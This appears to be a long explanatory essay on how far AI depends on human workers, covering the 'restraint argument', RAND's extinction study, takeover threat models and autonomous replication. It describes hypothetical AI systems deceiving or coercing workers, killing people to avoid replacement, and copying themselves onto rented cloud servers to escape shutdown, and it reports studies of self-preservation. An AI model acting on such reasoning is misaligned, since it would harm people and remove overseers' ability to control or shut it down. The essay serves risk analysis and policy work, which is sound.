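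Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with a roboticist who devised a set of household tasks that robots then mastered within months. He used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He did not cut his estimate further because a robot that performs well in a video may fail on a different table in different light. He points out that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. His experience suggests that even when robots manage a task sooner than forecasters expected, the forecasters can still be right that the product will take years.

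### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to keep using specialised robots, because an arm bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. The arm does 95 to 99% of the job, and a person brings it parts or fixes it when it breaks. This arrangement makes business sense and could continue for decades without companies ever automating the remaining work.

If a billion people did the physical work an advanced economy needs and machines took over 99% of it, the remaining 1% would add up to ten million full-time jobs. The number of people needed would probably be higher, because the work would be scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for five minutes a day, somebody has to live near it.

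Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks too. She compares this with software, where programmers automated chess and arithmetic separately, but one kind of model then learned coding, essay writing and conversation at about the same time. The comparison is reasonable for controlling robots, but a general-purpose model still needs a robot at the mine to do the physical work. Lee therefore watches humanoids. If robots improve quickly but few of the new ones are humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential.

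### How many people does AI need now?

AI becomes self-sufficient when it no longer needs any people. Cotra expects earlier milestones to matter more for policy. One example is an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs the whole workforce in much the same way.

Lee agrees that an AI could run a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing to obey. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. The difference matters because a few thousand people are much easier to bribe or coerce than tens of millions.

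In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to an industry if its people left. At "adequacy", the machines could still produce something without them. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming hasn't even reached adequacy, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle without farmers.

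Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as robots spread. Adequacy in production would not guarantee self-sufficiency, because machines could still wear out faster than the industry replaced them.

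Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how the number of essential people changes. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Globaia's map of 109 stages in the AI supply chain could be a starting point.

Anyone attempting the count would first have to define "need". Most of the work at TSMC goes into maintaining today's enormous output. Supplying one data centre with replacement chips would take far fewer people, but almost all the same skills. The smallest workforce that could keep some AI running is therefore probably far smaller than the current supply-chain workforce, though it can't shrink in proportion to the amount of AI. The count would also have to include the farmers, doctors and builders who keep the essential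 workers alive.

### Machines the size of bacteria

AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Cotra imagines extremely capable AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories. The research might produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually, AI software might run inside bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

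Bacteria show that self-reproduction at this scale is physically possible without quartz mines or chip-making equipment. They can also multiply very quickly. If a machine and all its copies reproduced every hour, the machine would have almost 17 million descendants after a day, as long as materials and energy lasted. The supply of gear reducers, factory sites and shipping would no longer limit how fast their numbers grew.

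But bacteria don't run AI models, and nobody knows how to make a cell that does. The tiny machines would have to do the computing themselves or build and power something that could. Designing them would also take experiments, and faster AI wouldn't shorten the time needed to grow the cell cultures.

Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but this could require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Similarly, machines made of steel and plastic may never match human hands, which heal themselves when cut.

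Cotra argues that a very low probability for this route is hard to justify, because nobody can say how quickly AI far more intelligent than people would discover new technology. Neither she nor Lee estimates its probability separately. If this route succeeded, counting robots or essential workers might give little warning, because AI could still depend on tens of millions of people until shortly before the new machines replaced them.

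## Does needing people limit the danger from AI?

AI systems can't yet sustain themselves, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would sooner or later stop them too. Some people see this as a safeguard, because an AI system that understood this dependence would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

### The restraint argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes this argument in reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. Its reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

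1. AI systems run on power plants, chips and other equipment that people operate, repair and replace.
2. If everyone died, that equipment would fail and the AI systems would stop.
3. An AI system with long-term goals would value its own survival, because it could not pursue those goals after it had stopped.
4. The system would understand that it depends on people.
5. It would therefore not kill everyone while it still needed them.

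The conclusion holds only while an AI system needs people, and even then the system might kill a large part of the population or take power over the rest.

AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years. Meta's failure counts suggest that many would last longer, but this hardly affects the second premise, since most data centres would lose power within days. AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to run power plants and chip factories by itself, but argues that it could not be sure without trying, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands would not settle the matter, because making chips also takes skills that most people lack.

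*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a related argument from one sceptic. The sceptic expects very intelligent AI to arrive before AI that can survive without human infrastructure. If such AI brought down civilisation, it would stop running, and some people would outlive it. This version does not depend on what the AI values, so it also applies to a system that is indifferent to its own survival or makes a mistake. It holds only if the AI would stop running before the last people died.

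### RAND's extinction study

RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

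The team worked through three scenarios. The findings in the table come from Vermeer's article and from The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | All of the 12,000-plus warheads together would probably leave survivors | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would escape infection | Possible, but the team could not say how likely |
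| Potent greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make a few hundred megatons without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI system trying to cause extinction would therefore have to target the survivors too. It might, for example, launch nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived a pandemic.

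The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

The condition about maintainers fits the pathogen scenario well. By the time AI had to find isolated survivors, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly have shut down, according to the report. The condition fits the gas scenario much less well, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and the warming would continue after the AI had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for that scenario leaves out survival without maintainers. The main protection there is that the work would be hard to hide. Making 300 megatons over ten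 years would require chemical plants with many workers to produce 30 megatons a year.

Critics of the study objected that it covered only three methods and that a more capable AI might find others. Defenders replied that even a superhuman system has a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe another method that would work. That request is reasonable, but failing to meet it would be weak evidence that no such method exists, since critics can't describe weapons that haven't been invented yet.

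The critics' other, more serious objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI system that seized power in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors. Defenders answered that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That means the omission was not a mistake, but also that the study's conclusion offers little reassurance about takeover.

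### Would an AI system hold back?

The restraint argument holds only if AI values its own survival, which is the trait that many safety researchers fear. AI Impacts accepts that a system might lack long-term goals. Such a system would have no reason to spare its operators, though it would also have less reason to seek power over them. AI Impacts adds that some people kill others and themselves, so murder-suicide can't be ruled out for AI. A person who wanted everyone dead could also direct an AI system that was indifferent to the outcome.

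The argument requires AI systems to have a motive to preserve themselves, but the evidence for this in existing systems is too thin to rely on yet. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight traits that could lead to loss of control. They rated whether each study's test measured the trait it was meant to measure, covered the whole trait, and would carry over to real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, but with serious weaknesses. This rating is not a probability, and the studies covered models only up to mid-2025.

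Even a system that valued survival would have to compare two risks. It would hold back only if

chance of surviving by waiting > chance of surviving without people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system which knows a new version is about to replace it might kill everyone even if its own odds of survival were poor. If it had a 1% chance of avoiding replacement and a 5% chance of keeping itself running without people, killing everyone would make it five times as likely to survive, though it would still very probably destroy itself. A system that expected to run undisturbed for years, while companies automated the economy around it, would do much better to wait. Needing people is therefore the weakest restraint on a system when they are about to shut it down.

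The system might also underestimate how much it depends on people. Much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running has never been written down, so a system could read everything published about chipmaking and still not realise how much it lacked. If it killed people in the mistaken belief that it could run without them, it would eventually stop working too.

A third weakness is that the system would not need everything on the first day. Critics of the restraint argument say that a single working site would be enough to rebuild from, and some arithmetic supports them as far as chips are concerned. Suppose the AI controlled 100,000 GPUs but could get by with 10,000. If 9% failed each year, the higher rate used for data centres, it would reach that point after

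ln(10) / 0.0908 = 25 years,

and at the 3% rate after more than 70. Wear would shorten both periods, but chips stored in boxes would lengthen them. The 10,000 GPUs would draw somewhat more than 10 megawatts, which a large solar farm with batteries could supply.

Upkeep would be much harder. Without repairs, the cooling loop and the robots in the earlier data centre examples would fail long before the chips. The AI would need enough robots and spare parts to keep the pumps, the inverters and the robots themselves working. It could salvage parts from an abandoned world, but it would have to start making chips before its stock ran out. So needing people could stop restraining the AI well before it was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. The restraint would end once the AI was confident that it could become self-sufficient within a couple of decades, starting from what it already controlled.

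A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post similarly complains that it overstates the obstacles because it doesn't look for ways around them, as an AI would. The reader agrees that AI would need people for some time and thinks the interesting question is how long.

### Takeover without extinction

An AI takeover means AI systems gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not people survive. A system that needed people would have several ways to keep them working.

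The simplest way for an AI system to get people to work for it is to pay them. Power-plant workers already do their jobs for owners they have never met, and most would keep doing them if an AI system controlled the company's bank account. The system could also deceive workers so that they didn't know it was in control. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, also raises the possibility of forced labour, though he thinks people might accept the arrangement willingly if the AI's knowledge improved their lives.

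AI Impacts responds that the AI would have to win the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, which is much harder than persuading a small chosen group. That is a good answer if those people have to know whom they are serving, but a weaker one if they only have to turn up for work. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need to direct, but neither thinks it would have to wait until it could do without people.

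Common definitions of loss of control likewise don't mention self-sufficiency. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model could meet that definition while still depending on people to maintain its servers.

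People could lose control of AI in several ways that don't require it to kill its maintainers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys experts' statements and finds predictions that range from a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative to a gradual handover, as AI replaces people in business, politics and social life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

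If an AI took over but still needed human workers, people would have some power because they could refuse to work. To use that power, they would have to know that the AI was in charge, agree to strike, and hold out together across many countries. The AI could reward those who kept working, and a strike at power plants would also cut off the strikers' own electricity and water.

### Programs that run where they should not

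Some AI safety tests check whether a program can copy itself to another computer and keep running after its developer tries to stop it. This kind of software persistence requires far less than physical self-sufficiency, because other people will maintain the new computer. For example, technicians in a large data centre replace failed servers without knowing what their customers run on them.

If a copy of an AI model needed eight GPUs, rented from a cloud company at $2 an hour each, it would have to earn about $140,000 a year to pay for them. A program good enough to do skilled remote work might earn that much, and the people keeping it running would see only a customer who paid on time. The program would depend on the grid, the chip factories and the cloud company's staff as much as any other customer does, so it would have good reason not to interfere with them.

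The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes early steps toward autonomous replication. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers the program code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that researchers had presented as its own. But models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", their lowest category, because the two studies they reviewed conflict.

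The February 2026 report also judged that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require. The agents lost track of their progress and failed on longer tasks. The report noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

That judgement already needs some updating. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete half the time, has doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a horizon of at least 16 hours of skilled human work. METR considers its own tests unreliable beyond that length. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete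 a 40-hour task about 18% of the time. That is a long way from running for months without help, though an agent that noticed its errors and tried again would do better. METR's tasks take place on a computer, so the trend is evidence about software persistence but very little evidence about whether machines could do physical maintenance, such as changing pumps.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* compares several actions by AI agents in 2026 to those of the rogue systems researchers fear, but people still controlled the hardware the agents ran on.

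Physical control of the hardware helps people stop an AI agent only if they know which machines to unplug. An agent running on one developer's servers is easy to stop, but copies spread over a hundred rented accounts would be much harder to trace, and the servers' owners might need convincing before they cut off paying customers.

### When people depend on AI

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the idea of an off switch assumes people can recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. The last of these becomes harder as AI takes over essential services.

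Suppose a transmission company let an AI system run its control room and its last human crew retired. The company would still have the legal right and a physical switch to turn the system off. But training operators for a particular grid takes years, so turning the system off could cause a regional blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the test should be whether the company could reverse the arrangement in practice. They think independent backup systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures can keep the disruption from a shutdown small.

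Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) predicts that people will gradually lose critical thinking, decision-making and other abilities as AI outcompetes them. He does not measure this loss, but Voyager's lost paperwork shows that specialised knowledge can vanish this way.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) puts the problem into a simple mathematical model. In it, people either keep abilities that do not depend on AI or rely on it completely. Independence has a price, since independent people have slightly fewer children in a normal generation. But when the AI fails, only they have any. If independence lowers the number of children by a fraction c, and the AI fails in a fraction p of generations, these assumptions imply that the population grows fastest in the long run when

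share of independent people = p / c,

up to a maximum of 100%. With a cost of 10% and a failure once in 50 generations, the share is 0.02 / 0.1 = 20%.

A society with enough independent people to insure it against occasional failures could still have too few to keep AI in check. In the paper's example, at least 40% of people must be independent for obedient AI systems to multiply faster than self-directed ones, even if people can tell the two apart perfectly. Real societies will decide how much to rely on AI within years, long before differences in birth rates could matter, so the numbers have no predictive value, but the distinction between insuring against failure and controlling AI is useful.

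AI and people can depend on each other. AI might need people to repair its power plants while people need AI to run them. Each side could then do great harm to the other, and neither could easily do without the other. This would give both sides a reason for restraint, but robots would keep reducing AI's need for people, while people's need for AI would not automatically shrink.

### Should anyone slow down automated repair?

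Machines that repair themselves would be very valuable after a pandemic or a war. If a disease killed 99.99% of chip workers, the share in RAND's example, about nine of TSMC's more than 90,000 employees would be left. In a far milder pandemic, a region might lose half its line workers and take twice as long to restore power after each storm. Robots that cleared roads and replaced insulators and pumps would save lives in either case. They would also remove one of the few physical limits on an AI system that no longer needed its operators.

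Yamakawa describes the other option, in which people deliberately delay AI's ability to sustain itself because their physical work gives them something to bargain with. He thinks this is also dangerous, because a system designed to go on existing might resist the delay, and the policy could then cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. He also asked several chatbots how hard it would be to develop 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone. From their answers he concluded that full independence could take over a century, but he warns readers not to put much trust in such predictions.

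The bargaining power people have from being needed would be temporary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a useful AI system with a strong drive to preserve itself might make a deal with people, but would probably keep to it only until it could take over. The delay could still be worthwhile if researchers used the extra years to make AI systems safer.

Holding back every kind of automated repair seems unwise. More people would die in any disaster that killed or scattered repair crews, and the restriction would do nothing to stop a takeover that left the workforce alive. It would be better to automate what survivors need first and hold back automation of what AI lacks most. A feeder that reroutes power around a fault, or a pumping station that starts its own spare pump, needs only a cheap controller. It helps survivors immediately and barely brings AI closer to self-sufficiency.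 Survivors could go years without new AI chips and robots, but an AI population would eventually need them. Keeping people essential in those two industries would preserve most of the constraint on AI, with far fewer deaths than holding back all automated repair.

This line would be hard to maintain. Chipmakers have a strong financial reason to automate repairs, and one country's restrictions would put its companies at a disadvantage. General-purpose robots would blur the line further, because a robot that could learn to mend any pump could learn to mend one in a chip factory. Such a policy would probably delay that automation by a few years at best.

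Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. Apart from the research, these measures would make extinction harder to cause, no matter who or what attempted it. Unlike relying on an AI's restraint, they would work equally well if the AI had no interest in its own survival.

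### What to watch for

AI Impacts suggests that an AI system practising making chips or running its own power grid would be a physical warning sign, much easier to detect than a system lying about its goals. It also considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild its own supply chain. But if Cotra is right about the economic incentives, companies will automate chip factories and power plants openly, and the practice will look like ordinary business to investigators.

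More useful signs would show how much the machines still need people. Factory owners could record what share of breakdowns is resolved without anyone touching the equipment, and whether robots also repair the repair robots. They could also keep staff out of a site for a planned period and measure how long it runs. No chip factory appears to have finished a wafer with nobody inside for three months, and doing so would be a clear sign that a major constraint had weakened.

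For software, the Singapore Consensus recommends tracking abilities that could come before a loss of control, including autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and an agent's ability to improve the program that runs it. Uuk and colleagues want more realistic tests, independent evaluators and systems for reporting incidents. They caution that people might not detect the most severe incidents, or might be unable to recover from them, so reporting can't replace testing before release.

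People's dependence on AI needs its own measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too much on AI. A utility could hold one by switching its AI off for a day and letting the crew run the grid by hand, ideally in mild weather and with neighbouring grid operators ready to help. If the crew could no longer do it, the utility would find out while it still had time to train people.

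Cloud companies could also make it harder for escaped programs to hide by checking the identity of anyone who rents a large number of GPUs. Models could not reliably get past identity checks when the report appeared, but the checks will need to be strengthened as models improve.
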